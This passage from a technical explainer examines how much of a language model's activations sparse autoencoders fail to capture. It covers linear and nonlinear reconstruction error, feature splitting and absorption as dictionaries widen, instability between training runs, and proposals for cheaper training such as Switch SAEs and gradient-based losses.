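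Shrinkage explains only part of the linear error. The reconstructions from Google's SAEs were about 10% shorter than the activations. If the linear map had only corrected for this, the error it predicted would have pointed in the same direction as the activation, with a cosine similarity close to 1, but the similarity was about 0.5.

### What happens as dictionaries grow

Engels and colleagues then compared SAEs of different widths with about the same number of active latents. The linear error shrank as the dictionaries grew. The nonlinear error stayed roughly constant in the middle layers of both Gemma models and fell somewhat in other layers. Since wider dictionaries learn more features, they concluded that the features not yet learned must be mostly in the linear error.

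*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, gives the curve fitted to the total error for layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B as 0.186 + 2.708n^−0.317. The curve levels off at 0.186 as n grows. The table compares it with the formula for GPT-4.

| Latents | Variance unexplained, GPT-4 (128 active) | Variance unexplained, Gemma 2 9B (about 60 active) |
|---|---|---|
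| 16,384 | 43% | 31% |
| 1 million | 28% | 22% |
| 16 million | 23% | 20% |
| 1 billion | 20% | 19% |
| No limit | 18% | 19% |

If the Gemma curve is right, features that a larger SAE of the same kind would find account for about 40% of the error with 16,384 latents, but only about 15% with a million. The billion-latent row is an extrapolation for both models, as is the 16-million row for Gemma. Shi and colleagues warn that the constant describes the fitted curve and is not a proven limit for every possible method.

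For Gemma, the floor of the total error is higher than the nonlinear error. Some linearly predictable error would therefore remain at any width, and Engels and colleagues suspect it comes from the dense part of the activation. So the linear error probably overestimates how much more a larger dictionary would capture.

They also found that larger SAEs mostly do poorly on the same tokens as smaller ones. Multiplying a small SAE's squared error on each token by a single constant predicted a larger SAE's error well, though less accurately as the difference in width grew. If missing features caused most of the error, we would expect a larger dictionary to reduce the error on tokens whose features it had learned and leave the rest unchanged. The consistency fits better with an error that larger dictionaries don't reduce. But it could also arise if some passages contain so many rare features that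 even the larger dictionary lacks most of them.

### Whether the nonlinear error contains missing features

Engels and colleagues tested for missing features more directly, using the length of a vector. If a vector is a sum of perpendicular features, each either absent or present at a fixed strength, its squared length is a linear function of the vector. For example, suppose "bridge" always adds 1.2 to the first entry and "San Francisco" always adds 0.8 to the second. When both are present, the vector is (1.2, 0.8) and its squared length is 1.44 + 0.64 = 2.08. Multiplying the vector entry by entry with the fixed vector (1.2, 0.8) and adding the products also gives 2.08. When only the bridge is present, both methods give 1.44. The squared length should also be approximately linear when features are nearly perpendicular and seldom appear together.

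If part of an SAE's error is a sum of missing features, a linear probe on the activation should predict that part's squared length well. Across 329 SAEs, the probes predicted the squared length of the nonlinear error notably worse than that of the linear error. This is the main reason the researchers think the nonlinear error contains fewer missing features.

They next trained new SAEs separately on the linear and nonlinear parts of the error from an SAE with 16,384 latents. The two parts were about equal in size. The SAE trained on the linear error left 54% of its variance unexplained, and the one trained on the nonlinear error left 59%. The latents from the nonlinear error also scored about 5 percentage points lower on an automated test of interpretability. Both differences are in the expected direction, but they are small. The second SAE still explained 41% of the variance in the nonlinear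 error, so that error contains a good deal of structure, even if the structure isn't made of the model's own features.

Whatever it consists of, the nonlinear error also affects the model's predictions. Adding either part of the error back to the reconstruction improved those predictions roughly in proportion to the size of that part.

A poor choice of active latents doesn't seem to be the main cause of the reconstruction error. When the researchers kept the dictionary but used a slower search to choose the active latents for each activation, the total unexplained variance fell by 3% to 5% and the nonlinear error hardly changed.

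The argument's weakest assumption is that a linear map can find the missing features. In superposition, the missing features overlap with those the SAE has found, so no linear map can separate them completely. Engels and colleagues tested how much this matters by using SAE reconstructions as artificial activations, since they knew every feature in them. They hid some of the features and added noise to imitate the other two sources of error. Their estimates of the dense part and of the error introduced by the SAE had correlations of 0.98 and 0.90 with the amounts of noise they had added.

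The method failed a harder check, in which the researchers built noiseless activations from 100,000 random directions in 4,000 dimensions and hid some of those directions. Missing features were the only source of error, yet the linear map could not account for all of it. The researchers think random directions lack the structure of real features, and earlier work also found them to be poor substitutes for real activations. But nobody knows how closely Sonnet's missing features resemble either artificial dataset. If those features overlap as much as the random directions did, some of the nonlinear error could consist of missing features.

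An experiment with medical text supports the idea that at least the linear error contains missing features. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025), in *Resurrecting the Salmon*, trained SAEs on layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B and 9B using only about 195,000 medical questions and answers. These SAEs explained roughly 15% to 20% more of the variance than Google's general-purpose SAEs and left less linear error, so a larger share of the remaining error was nonlinear. One would expect this if the general-purpose SAEs had no latents for many medical features. However, the text came mostly from exams and had a uniform layout, so some of the improvement may come from learning the layout instead of the medicine.

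### When one direction dominates

All these percentages depend on how the variance in a model's activations is spread over directions. Many language models produce enormous values, called massive activations, in a handful of entries on particular tokens. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) found that these can put up to 99.9% of the variance along a single direction. An SAE that reconstructs this direction gets an excellent score even if it reconstructs everything else poorly.

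Their clearest example is Qwen-2.5-7B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. SAEs with 64 active latents explained 99.96% of its variance but missed 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction. If that direction holds a share w of the variance and the SAE reconstructs it almost perfectly, then

$$\frac{\text{unexplained share outside the dominant direction}}{\text{unexplained share overall}} \approx \frac{1}{1 - w}$$

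In Qwen, only about 0.11% of the variance lies outside the dominant direction, so the overall figure understates the error in the remaining directions by a factor of about 890. The approximation was accurate to within 0.2% in all nine models the researchers checked.

Missing 33% of the remaining variance doesn't mean missing 33% of the remaining features, for the same reasons as before. The dominant direction also caused some of the loss. When Delisle and Tan removed that direction before training and added it back to the reconstruction, the error outside it fell by about 34% in Qwen but only 1% to 5% in the other models they tested, so most of the error remained even without the massive activations.

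If Sonnet's dictionaries explained close to 65% of the variance, Sonnet can't be as extreme a case as Qwen, because an SAE that reconstructs a dominant direction well explains at least that direction's share of the variance. Sonnet could still be a milder case. If one direction held half of its variance and the SAE reconstructed that direction perfectly, explaining 65% overall would mean explaining only 30% of the rest. The GPT-4 results are probably less affected, since Gao and colleagues scaled every activation to the same length before training. Delisle and Tan found that normalisation greatly reduces the problem in some published SAEs.

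### Why "dark matter" figures don't compare

Researchers often call what their tools fail to explain "dark matter", but they measure it in different ways. Shi and colleagues list three kinds of figures and warn against comparing them. Two of the figures come from Anthropic's later work on tracing computations, in the *Circuit Tracing* report and a set of case studies on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller production model.

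| Source | What the figure measures | Share unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| Templeton and colleagues | Variance of activations in Claude 3 Sonnet | At most 35% |
| Engels and colleagues | Variance of activations in Gemma 2 9B, extrapolated to unlimited width | 18.6% |
| *Circuit Tracing* | Paths from input to output in an 18-layer model, weighted by influence | 39% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku case studies | Prompts for which the researchers found no satisfying explanation | About 75% |

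The 39% in *Circuit Tracing* is the share of influence that passes through at least one error term on the way to the output, so it is not directly comparable to Sonnet's 35%. A longer path is more likely to include an error term, so this share can be large even when the error in each layer is small. The figure for Haiku depends on the researchers' judgment of what counts as a satisfying explanation. Neither figure can be converted into a number of missing features.

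Even figures for the same SAE can differ, depending on how the scores are averaged. Engels and colleagues report that about half of the error vector is predictable, but Shi and colleagues point out that this figure is an average of the scores for the vector's separate entries. Suppose an error has two entries with variances of 9 and 1, and a linear map predicts 90% of the variance in the first and 10% in the second. The average score is 50%, but the map predicts 82% of the total variance.

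Variance is also a poor guide to which missing features matter. Shi and colleagues describe an earlier study of a direction that had the highest variance at one place in a model but almost no effect on the output after the first token. An ordinary SAE used 593 latents to represent it, while an SAE trained to preserve the model's output used two. Reconstructing such a direction improves the score but takes up latents that could have represented something else.

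Conversely, a small part of an activation can have a large effect. In a 2026 report that the survey also covers, researchers isolated a component that accounted for only about 6% to 7% of the variance in the vectors for various concepts. When they swapped this component for that of another concept, the new concept appeared among the model's five most likely outputs in 59% of trials. Swapping everything except this component had the same effect in only 5% of trials. Because the component accounts for so little variance, an SAE could explain most of the variance and still miss much of the component, though the researchers did not test how much of it an SAE preserves.

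## Whether larger dictionaries add concepts or divide old ones

Training a wider dictionary helps with missing concepts only if the extra latents go to concepts that the smaller dictionary lacked. Templeton and colleagues found that this sometimes happened. The 4M and 34M dictionaries had a group of latents about earthquakes that had no counterpart in the 1M dictionary, where even the latents with the closest directions seemed unrelated. In other cases they found feature splitting, in which several narrower latents with similar directions replace one broad latent. The 1M dictionary had one latent for San Francisco, the 4M dictionary had two, and the 34M dictionary had eleven, each for something more specific.

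Between the smallest dictionary (1M) and the largest (34M), the number of live latents rose by a factor of 11.4 and the number of San Francisco latents by a factor of 11. If every live latent in the 1M dictionary had split this way, the resulting latents would have made up about 11.3 million of the 11.7 million live latents in the 34M dictionary, leaving only about 0.4 million for new concepts such as earthquakes. One city is too small a sample to show that latents generally split this way.

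Splitting can also shorten the list of missing concepts, even though the new latents only divide up subjects that the smaller dictionary already covered. For example, a latent for Camden would count in the borough search even if it had split off from a broader latent for London.

### Moving latents between dictionaries

Leask and colleagues added latents from a larger SAE to a smaller one to measure how many carried new information. If a latent carries information the smaller SAE lacks, adding it should improve the reconstruction. If the smaller SAE already has that information, the reconstruction will contain it twice and get worse. They called the first kind novel latents and the second kind reconstruction latents.

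The researchers had too many combinations to test, so they sorted latents by direction using cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. They counted a latent as novel if its similarity to every latent in the smaller SAE was below 0.7, because latents below that cutoff tended to improve the reconstruction.

In an SAE with 1,536 latents, trained on GPT-2 small, 657 (43%) were novel compared with an SAE half as wide. One of them fires on the phrase "make sure", and the most similar latents in the smaller SAE had a similarity of only about 0.3. The smaller SAE's squared error was 0.59 higher when this latent was active than when it was inactive, while the larger SAE's was only 0.29 higher. Random differences between training runs would explain few of the novel latents, because 94% of latents had a match in comparisons between SAEs of the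 same size.

Adding all the novel latents from the larger SAE to the smaller one cut the smaller SAE's error by almost 10%. The larger SAE's error was 18% lower, so the novel latents accounted for about half of the improvement. The other half came from replacing the smaller SAE's remaining latents with their counterparts from the larger one.

The cutoff affects what counts as new. Suppose a Camden latent's direction is the sum of a "London" part and a perpendicular part specific to Camden. If the two parts are equally long, the similarity to a London latent is 1/√2, or about 0.71, and the Camden latent counts as a division of an old one. If the Camden part is slightly longer, the latent counts as new. The right cutoff also varies between models. For two of Google's SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, Leask and colleagues had to lower it to 0.4.

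Their widest SAE had 98,304 latents, less than 1% of the number of live latents in Anthropic's largest, so the 43% figure can't be applied to Sonnet. But the result confirms that a larger dictionary can add concepts and divide old ones at the same time.

### Latents for combinations

Some latents in the larger SAEs were similar to several latents in the smaller one. Leask and colleagues explain this using coloured shapes as an example. A small dictionary could describe three colours and three shapes with six latents, two of which would be active for a blue square. A larger one could have nine latents, one for each combination of colour and shape, and only one would be active at a time.

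The sparsity penalty favours one latent for a combination of concepts over a separate latent for each concept. If "blue" and "square" are perpendicular directions of length 1, two separate latents have a total L1 penalty of 2λ. A single "blue square" latent gives the same reconstruction, but its direction has length √2, so the penalty is about 1.41λ. A dictionary with spare latents can therefore lower its loss by using them for common combinations, even though these contain no new information.

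The researchers looked for such combinations by training a second SAE on the decoder directions of an SAE with 49,152 latents. This "meta-SAE" had 2,304 latents and described each direction with about four of them. It broke a latent for Albert Einstein into parts for scientists, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Given only descriptions of a latent's parts, a language model picked the original latent from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

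Sonnet's 4M dictionary also has an Einstein latent. If the model represents Einstein only as a combination of broader features, a dictionary without that latent isn't missing a feature, even though a search for concepts would count Einstein as missing. But the meta-SAE explained 55% of the variance in the directions, so some of the remaining 45% may be specific to particular people and things.

### How a specific latent can silence a general one

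In a larger dictionary, a latent for a general concept may also fail to fire on some examples of that concept. In *A is for Absorption* (2024), Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues found this in an SAE with about 16,000 latents for an early layer of Gemma 2 2B. One latent fired on most words that start with S but not on "short", where a latent specific to that word fired instead.

The model still had the information that "short" starts with S. The direction of the "short" latent included a small "starts with S" component, and the latent fired strongly enough to make that component about as large as the one the general latent usually supplies. Switching off the "short" latent strongly reduced the model's ability to name the first letter, but it had no significant effect after the researchers removed the "starts with S" component from the latent.

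This is called feature absorption. Like a "blue square" latent, it reduces the sparsity penalty because one latent is active instead of two. In a test with four invented features, the SAE recovered all four when they occurred independently. When one feature occurred only together with another, the latent for the more general feature stopped firing whenever the specific one was present.

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested on a language model, including hundreds of public ones. It was more common in SAEs that were wider or had fewer active latents. Tian and colleagues found that latents become less sensitive as dictionaries grow, and absorption may be one reason. If absorption also occurs in Sonnet's dictionaries, a latent for London boroughs could stop firing on Camden once Camden has its own latent. The dictionary would gain a concept, but anyone using the broader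 latent to detect boroughs would miss Camden.

Splitting doesn't always leave such holes. In another SAE, the researchers found one latent for words starting with a lowercase "l" and another for words starting with an uppercase "L". Together, the two detected the letter well.

### Different latents from the same data

If a model has one definite set of features, two SAEs of the same width trained on the same activations should find many of the same ones. Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* by changing only the random initialization. They paired up the latents of the two SAEs and counted a pair as shared if the similarity was at least 0.7 for both the encoder and decoder directions. Only 30% were shared for SAEs with about 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, and 42% for SAEs with about 33,000 latents on Pythia 160M, a much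 smaller model.

Many of the unshared latents had clear meanings. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, while its closest counterpart in the other SAE fired on fragments of longer words. So a single training run probably misses many interpretable latents that another run of the same size would find.

Training more SAEs recovers only some of the latents that a single run misses. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs on Pythia, about 35% of each SAE's latents appeared in none of the other eight. If every latent had an independent 42% chance of appearing in each new run, only about 1% would be absent from all eight (0.58⁸ ≈ 0.013). Some latents must therefore recur reliably while others almost never do.

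Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) saw the same division in 96 SAEs trained on GPT-2, which they describe in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. About 52% of latents reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% reappeared in at most 5%, under a looser matching rule than Paulo and Belrose used. The unstable latents fired less often, and removing them had little effect on the reconstruction, even when the researchers removed four times as many of them as stable ones. More training reduced instability only up to a point, and about 8% of latents were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

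As a group, the unstable latents covered much the same part of the activation space in every run, so they weren't just noise, but each run divided that space along different directions. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this effect with 100 invented features. Eighty had their own independent directions, and the SAEs found them nearly every time. The other 20 all lay in one plane, and the latents for them reappeared only about a quarter of the time. Counting every latent that appears in any run would overstate how many features the model has, because many of the latents are alternative descriptions of the same thing.

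Sonnet's dictionaries may be more consistent than these results suggest, since both studies found that SAEs trained with an L1 penalty, as Sonnet's were, varied less between runs. In the GPT-2 experiments, 0.3% of latents were unstable in an L1 SAE with 62 active latents on average, compared with about 10% in a TopK SAE with 64. But Paulo and Belrose found less overlap as SAEs got wider, and Anthropic's were far wider than any they tested.

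### When common features take most of the latents

A feature manifold is a continuous feature with more than one dimension, such as Olah's example of the days of the week. An SAE can cover one with a few latents or with many. Michaud and colleagues trained SAEs on points from a circle and found that each added latent lowered the loss slightly, because each latent could then cover a shorter arc. The loss levelled off only after the SAE had used dozens of latents on the circle. If real features behave like this, a larger dictionary may use its latents to divide common features more finely and leave rare ones out.

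To work out how much this matters, the researchers treated training as a problem of allocating latents. Feature i is present on a fraction pᵢ of tokens, and the SAE gives it nᵢ of its N latents. If the features don't interfere with each other, the SAE's average loss is

$$\text{loss} = \sum_i p_i\, L(n_i), \qquad \sum_i n_i = N$$

where L(n) is the loss on a feature that has n latents. The model assumes that frequencies follow a power law, with pᵢ proportional to i^−(1+α). Zipf's law corresponds to α = 0, and a larger α means that features become rare more quickly down the list.

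In the simplest case, where each feature is a single direction that is either present or absent, the first latent for feature i lowers the average loss by pᵢ(1 − λ) and a second one gains nothing. As in the explanation of Sonnet's frequency pattern, the N latents therefore go to the N most common features. The loss that more latents could still remove is

$$(1-\lambda)\sum_{i>N} p_i \;\propto\; N^{-\alpha}$$

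which is a power law in the size of the dictionary when α is positive.

For manifolds, Michaud and colleagues assumed that L(n) falls as n^−β, so every extra latent helps a little. One more latent for feature i then lowers the average loss by about βpᵢnᵢ^−(1+β). In the best allocation this gain is the same for every feature, since otherwise moving a latent from one feature to another would lower the loss. Setting the gains equal gives

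$$n_i \;\propto\; p_i^{1/(1+\beta)} \;\propto\; i^{-(1+\alpha)/(1+\beta)}$$

The outcome depends on which exponent is larger. If α is less than β, the allocation declines slowly down the list, and the number of features found grows in proportion to N. If β is less than α, the allocation declines so fast that the most common features keep a fixed share of the latents however large the dictionary becomes. Feature i is found once its allocation reaches about one latent, which happens when N × i^−(1+α)/(1+β) reaches a constant. Solving for i gives

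$$\text{features found} \;\propto\; N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$$

With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, the exponent is 1.05/1.5 = 0.7, so a dictionary with ten times as many latents learns only about five times as many features (10^0.7 ≈ 5). Learning 85 times as many features would take about 570 times as many latents.

A single manifold can be enough to cause this. Michaud and colleagues simulated a dictionary with 100 million latents in which only the most common feature was a manifold and all the others were single directions, with α set to 0.5. The dictionary found just 3 million features, so about 97% of its latents went to the manifold. A short calculation gives nearly the same number. The manifold keeps taking latents until one more would lower the loss by no more than a latent for a new feature would. With β = 0.05 and 100 million latents, that happens when

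$$i^{-1.5} = 0.05 \times (10^8)^{-1.05}$$

or at about the 2.9 millionth feature.

The frequency study on Sonnet can't rule out this regime. When β is less than α, the frequency of the rarest feature found falls as N^−(1+β). With β = 0.05, that frequency would have been about 13 times lower in the 34M dictionary than in the 1M one. Anthropic found that it was roughly inversely proportional to the number of live latents, which would make it about 11 times lower, and the measurement was too rough to distinguish 11 from 13. The harmless regime would also give nearly the same result if α is close to zero. In either regime, a dictionary would need very roughly a billion live latents to include a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens. The regimes differ in how many of those latents would represent distinct features and how many would divide up common ones.

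### Whether this happens in real models

Michaud and colleagues left open which regime real SAEs are in, because nobody knows α or β. They suggested values of α between about 0.5 and 0.7, based on slopes of −0.57 and −0.74 they measured for firing rates in Google's SAEs. But their own formula gives the slope as −(1+α), so those measurements would make α negative and put the SAEs in the harmless regime. The measurements are only weak evidence for that regime, however, because latents that divide up one common feature could all fire at similar rates and make the slope flatter than that of the underlying features.

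The researchers also suggested taking α from the rate at which language models improve with size, though they called this highly speculative. Two earlier studies had measured exponents of 0.07 and 0.34, and the size of the problem depends heavily on which is right.

| α | Increase in features found from ten times the latents, if β = 0.05 |
|---|---|
| Below 0.05 | 10 times |
| 0.07 | 9.6 times |
| 0.34 | 6.1 times |
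| 0.5 | 5.0 times |
| 0.7 | 4.1 times |

The value of 0.05 for β is roughly what Michaud and colleagues measured on artificial data made of points on hollow spheres of six to eight dimensions. On the higher-dimensional spheres, the loss kept falling as latents were added, up to at least 10,000.

Real features, however, can vary in strength, so the distance from the centre should vary too. When the researchers let it vary between 0.5 and 2, the loss levelled off after about two latents per dimension, one for each direction along each axis. They thought this was probably the strongest argument that manifolds won't cause problems in practice.

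A likely reason is that a ReLU latent has a fixed threshold. Suppose a latent fires when the activation's component along its direction exceeds 0.9. If the activation is at a distance of 1 from the centre, the latent fires only when the activation is within 26 degrees of its direction. At a distance of 2, it fires within 63 degrees, and at 0.5 it never fires. Narrow latents therefore can't divide up a feature neatly when its strength varies. This result is reassuring for Sonnet's dictionaries, which used ReLU latents, but it may not apply to TopK SAEs, which have no fixed threshold.

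If many latents shared a manifold, neighbouring ones should also point in nearly the same direction. Michaud and colleagues found few such pairs in Google's SAEs for Gemma 2 2B. Some of these SAEs had between 10 and 100 latents with a similarity above 0.97 to their nearest neighbour, but in the one SAE they checked, all of those neighbours were dead. In an image-recognition model, a meaningful fraction of latents had very close neighbours, though some of these may have been duplicates.

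A later study of a language model found more division. For *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) trained five types of SAE on Llama 3.1 8B and examined how they represent years, colours, days of the week and other continuous concepts. The SAEs spread each concept over many more latents than the number of dimensions it occupies. Among the latents for calendar years, some responded to the last digit, firing for every tenth year, while others indicated the decade. The latents overlapped, and the researchers considered many of them redundant.

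This shows that SAEs do divide real manifolds, but not which regime they are in. The harmful regime requires common manifolds to keep absorbing latents as the dictionary grows, but Bhalla and colleagues tested only two widths, 8 and 16 times the activation dimension. They also suggest that manifolds explain some of the differences between training runs, since a curve can be divided into overlapping pieces in many equally good ways.

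### Whether there is a finite list to complete

If a model has a fixed list of features, it makes sense to ask what fraction of them a dictionary has found. Peng and colleagues make the best theoretical case for such a list. They assume that every activation is an exact sum of at most K features from one list, that all combinations of K features occur, and that the features' strengths vary freely. Under these assumptions, they prove that no other dictionary can describe the activations exactly with fewer than K latents at a time. Any exact dictionary with fewer latents in total than the list has features must sometimes use at least 2K at once.

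They illustrate why with the example of someone who sees a tree beside a pavement every day. A single word for the pair would be convenient, but describing a tree on its own would then require a second word to cancel the pavement. Separate words for "tree" and "pavement" work better if the two sometimes occur apart.

The coloured shapes don't meet the theorem's assumptions. Each object has exactly one colour and one shape, both at a fixed strength, so nine latents, one for each combination, can describe every object perfectly with only one active at a time. The disagreement between the two groups therefore depends partly on whether a model's features vary independently, as trees and pavements do, or come in fixed combinations.

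Peng and colleagues also found evidence in real models, though these were embedding models, not chat models like Sonnet. About 70% of the latents in SAEs with a width of 4,096 had a match in all five larger SAEs, the largest of which had 131,072 latents. If splitting always replaced broad latents with narrower ones, far fewer would have survived. Some latents for broad categories got worse as the SAE grew, then recovered at larger widths. A latent lost to splitting may therefore return if the dictionary becomes large enough.

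*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion for dictionaries trained with an L1 penalty. In the best dictionary of this kind, no latent is active only when some other latent is also active. A general latent for base64 text (data encoded as characters) therefore can't stay active throughout that text alongside a more specific latent for its digits. As the dictionary gets wider, the best solution keeps dividing the data until every distinct direction among the activations has its own latent. Dorrell also shows that the loss Anthropic used for Sonnet has the same best solutions as the standard L1 loss, apart from scaling.

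The two theories differ because they assume different training objectives. Peng and colleagues fix the maximum number of active latents and minimise only the reconstruction error, so merging two features into one latent helps only if it reduces that error. An L1 penalty also favours merging when the merged latent has a smaller total activity. Dorrell's limit requires an unrealistically wide dictionary and ignores the restrictions that a real encoder imposes, so it doesn't predict how a dictionary with a billion latents would behave on Sonnet. But it implies that the training loss has no natural stopping point at which the dictionary matches the model's own features.

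The number of features an SAE finds can depend on the penalty, even in a network with a known number of meaningful features. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) compares the problem to measuring a coastline, which gets longer as the ruler gets shorter. The study trained SAEs of increasing width on a small network that had learned three simple logical tasks. With a penalty weight of 0.1 or more, the number of features levelled off as the SAE grew. With a weight of 0.01 it kept rising, and with a weight of 10 the SAE suppressed the features entirely. A count that levels off is therefore a good sign, but researchers would also have to show that it changes little under other reasonable penalties.

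Leask and colleagues conclude that no single dictionary width gives a unique and complete set of indivisible features, and they recommend choosing the width that suits the task. They are unsure whether such a set exists. If it doesn't, Olah's estimate that at least 99% of features are missing isn't a percentage of any fixed total. The borough result avoids this problem because London has 32 boroughs regardless of how the activations are divided.

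## Attempts to find more features for less computation

Templeton and colleagues suggested two ways to train a full dictionary with less compute. Researchers could train SAEs more efficiently, so that the same amount of compute produces more latents. Or they could make SAEs learn from fewer examples, so that finding rare features takes less text. A tenfold improvement in either would cut the training compute tenfold.

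Several groups have since tried to find more features or to use less computation. Most measured reconstruction error, which depends mainly on common features, and few checked whether their dictionaries had features for rarer concepts.

### Sending each activation to one small autoencoder

A mixture of experts divides a network into parts, called experts, and runs only one or a few of them on each input. Some large language models work this way. *Efficient Dictionary Learning with Switch Sparse Autoencoders* (Mudide, Engels and colleagues, 2024) applied the idea to SAEs, so that an SAE doesn't have to calculate every latent for every token.

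A Switch SAE consists of many small SAEs, called experts, and a router. The router is a single layer that gives each expert a probability based on the activation. Only the most probable expert encodes and decodes the activation. Its output is multiplied by its probability, which lets training adjust the router as well. An extra loss term pushes the router to send about the same number of activations to each expert.

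For activations with D entries, a dictionary of F latents and E experts, the earlier rule for counting operations gives, per training token,

$$\text{ordinary SAE: } 12DF \qquad\qquad \text{Switch SAE: } \frac{12DF}{E} + 6DE$$

The last term is for the router. With 768 entries, 24,576 latents and 16 experts, it adds only about 0.5%.

Mudide and colleagues trained SAEs on the residual stream of GPT-2 small, using about 820 million tokens. Switch SAEs often reached the same error as ordinary TopK SAEs with about a tenth of the compute. Under the square law, a tenfold reduction would allow about three times as many features for the same compute. In the earlier hypothetical model with 80 layers, it would reduce the compute needed for a billion latents per layer from 190 times the model's training compute to 19 times.

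The comparison counts all of the TopK SAE's calculations, although Gao and colleagues wrote code that uses sparsity to reduce them by up to sixfold. A Switch SAE could use similar code, so the two savings might combine.

At the same width of 24,576 latents, Switch SAEs consistently had a higher error than TopK SAEs, though they mostly beat ReLU SAEs, the type that Anthropic used for Sonnet. The gap with TopK SAEs narrowed as the dictionaries grew. It was also small on the residual stream. At layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, Switch SAEs left 4.5% of the variance unexplained, compared with 3.9% for TopK SAEs. The gap was larger on the MLP output of layer 8 in GPT-2, where the figures were 26.7% and 21.8%.

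Duplication probably explains the gap. A feature such as "inside quotation marks" can occur in text on any subject, so its activations go to several experts, each of which needs its own latent for the feature. In Switch SAEs, 5% to 10% of latents had a neighbour with a cosine similarity above 0.9, compared with practically none in the TopK SAEs. The share tended to rise with the number of experts.

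The duplicated features seem to be mostly common ones. Mudide and colleagues had a language model predict from a latent's description whether the latent would fire on a passage. For Switch SAEs of the same width as the TopK SAE, the predictions were right more often than the TopK SAE's on passages where the latent fired, and less often where it didn't. They took this as a sign that frequent features were duplicated, since such features are easier to detect but also produce more false positives. If so, some of the extra latents that routing makes possible represent concepts the dictionary already had. The study shows a lower error per unit of compute, but it didn't test which concepts had latents, so it doesn't show whether Switch SAEs cover rare concepts better.

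In principle, routing could also make the cost grow more slowly. If researchers add experts as the dictionary gets wider, the formula gives the lowest cost at E = √(2F), and the operations per token then grow only with the square root of F. The amount of text still grows in proportion to F, so the total compute grows as F^1.5 instead of F². Going from 11.7 million latents to a billion would then take about 790 times as much compute, instead of 7,300 times. But a billion latents would require about 45,000 experts, and the largest number in the experiments was 128.

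Routing doesn't reduce the amount of text needed to learn a rare feature, and may increase it. If routing splits a feature's examples evenly among four experts, each expert has to learn the feature from a quarter of them.

### Later designs for cheaper encoders

Mudide and colleagues suggested removing duplicates, improving the router or letting several experts work on each activation. *Beyond Redundancy* (2025) addresses duplication with an SAE made of several specialised experts.

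*Kronecker Factorization Improves Efficiency and Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders* (Kurochkin, Aksenov and colleagues, 2025) reduces the encoder's computation by building latents from shared units. Its method, KronSAE, divides the dictionary into groups and calculates a small number of units for each group. Every latent is a pair of these units and fires only when both are active. For example, pairing 32 units with another 32 gives 1,024 latents, but the encoder calculates only 64 numbers.

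KronSAE's encoder needs less compute, but for the same total compute, KronSAE matched strong existing designs on variance explained and did not clearly beat them. Its latents were more interpretable. Pairing units could suit concepts that are combinations, such as "blue square". It is less clear that pairing would help with an isolated rare name, because a latent for Camden would have to share both of its units with other latents in the group. Kurochkin and colleagues also designed KronSAE to be combined with other types of SAE, including Switch SAEs.

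### Using gradients to learn from less text

For the second route, Templeton and colleagues pointed to an idea that Anthropic had described a month before the Sonnet paper. An ordinary SAE learns only from activations, so it has no information about which parts of an activation the model later uses. The gradient of the model's loss provides some of that information because it approximates how much the loss would change with a small change in each entry of the activation.

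The proposal, called attribution dictionary learning, multiplies each latent's activity by the gradient along its decoder direction. The result, the latent's attribution, estimates how much the latent affects the model's loss. If **g** is the gradient, the SAE's loss becomes

$$\lvert \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}} \rvert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i + \alpha \sum_i \lvert f_i\, \mathbf{d}_i \cdot \mathbf{g} \rvert + \beta\, \lvert (\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}) \cdot \mathbf{g} \rvert$$

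The first two terms are the usual reconstruction error and sparsity penalty. The third favours explanations in which only a few latents affect the model's loss, and the fourth penalises reconstruction errors that affect that loss.

The toy SAE from the beginning, which reconstructs (1.2, 0.8) as (1.1, 0.7), shows the effect of the fourth term. Suppose the model's next prediction depends only on the second entry, with **g** = (0, −0.5). The squared error is 1.45 without the "bridge" latent and 0.65 without the "San Francisco" latent, so removing "bridge" increases the ordinary loss more. Removing "San Francisco" increases the fourth term more, since before multiplying by β that term is 0.40 without "San Francisco" and 0.05 without "bridge". The fourth term would therefore make a feature that is weak but important to the output more likely to get a latent.

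This could help with rare features that strongly affect the output when they occur. Each token would also supply two vectors to learn from, the activation and the gradient. Calculating gradients requires a backward pass through the model, but that takes little compute compared with training a wide dictionary. In the hypothetical 80-layer model, producing both the activations and the gradients would take at most about 1% of the model's training compute.

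Anthropic's researchers briefly tried the loss with gradient terms on a one-layer transformer. At first glance, the features seemed "about equally good" to their normal ones. The trial did not show that the loss needed less text or covered rare concepts better. The researchers didn't consider the result conclusive and planned to return to the idea, perhaps after a few months. In 2025, Anthropic trained its much larger cross-layer transcoders with a reconstruction error and a sparsity penalty, but no gradient terms. *Circuit Tracing* mentions other groups' work on SAEs that use gradient information.

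### Making rare features learn faster

An SAE learns a rare feature slowly because training can adjust the feature's latent only when the feature occurs. BeFOND, a method described in *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (Vafaii, Rao and colleagues, 2026), is meant to make better use of those few occurrences. It replaces the encoder with a repeated calculation in which latents compete to explain an activation.

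Suppose two latents have the overlapping directions (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6), and the activation is (1, 0), so only the first feature is present. An encoder that compares the activation with each direction separately gets 1 for the first latent and 0.8 for the second, so the second may fire by mistake. In the repeated calculation, the first latent accounts for the whole activation and leaves nothing for the second to explain, which is called explaining away.

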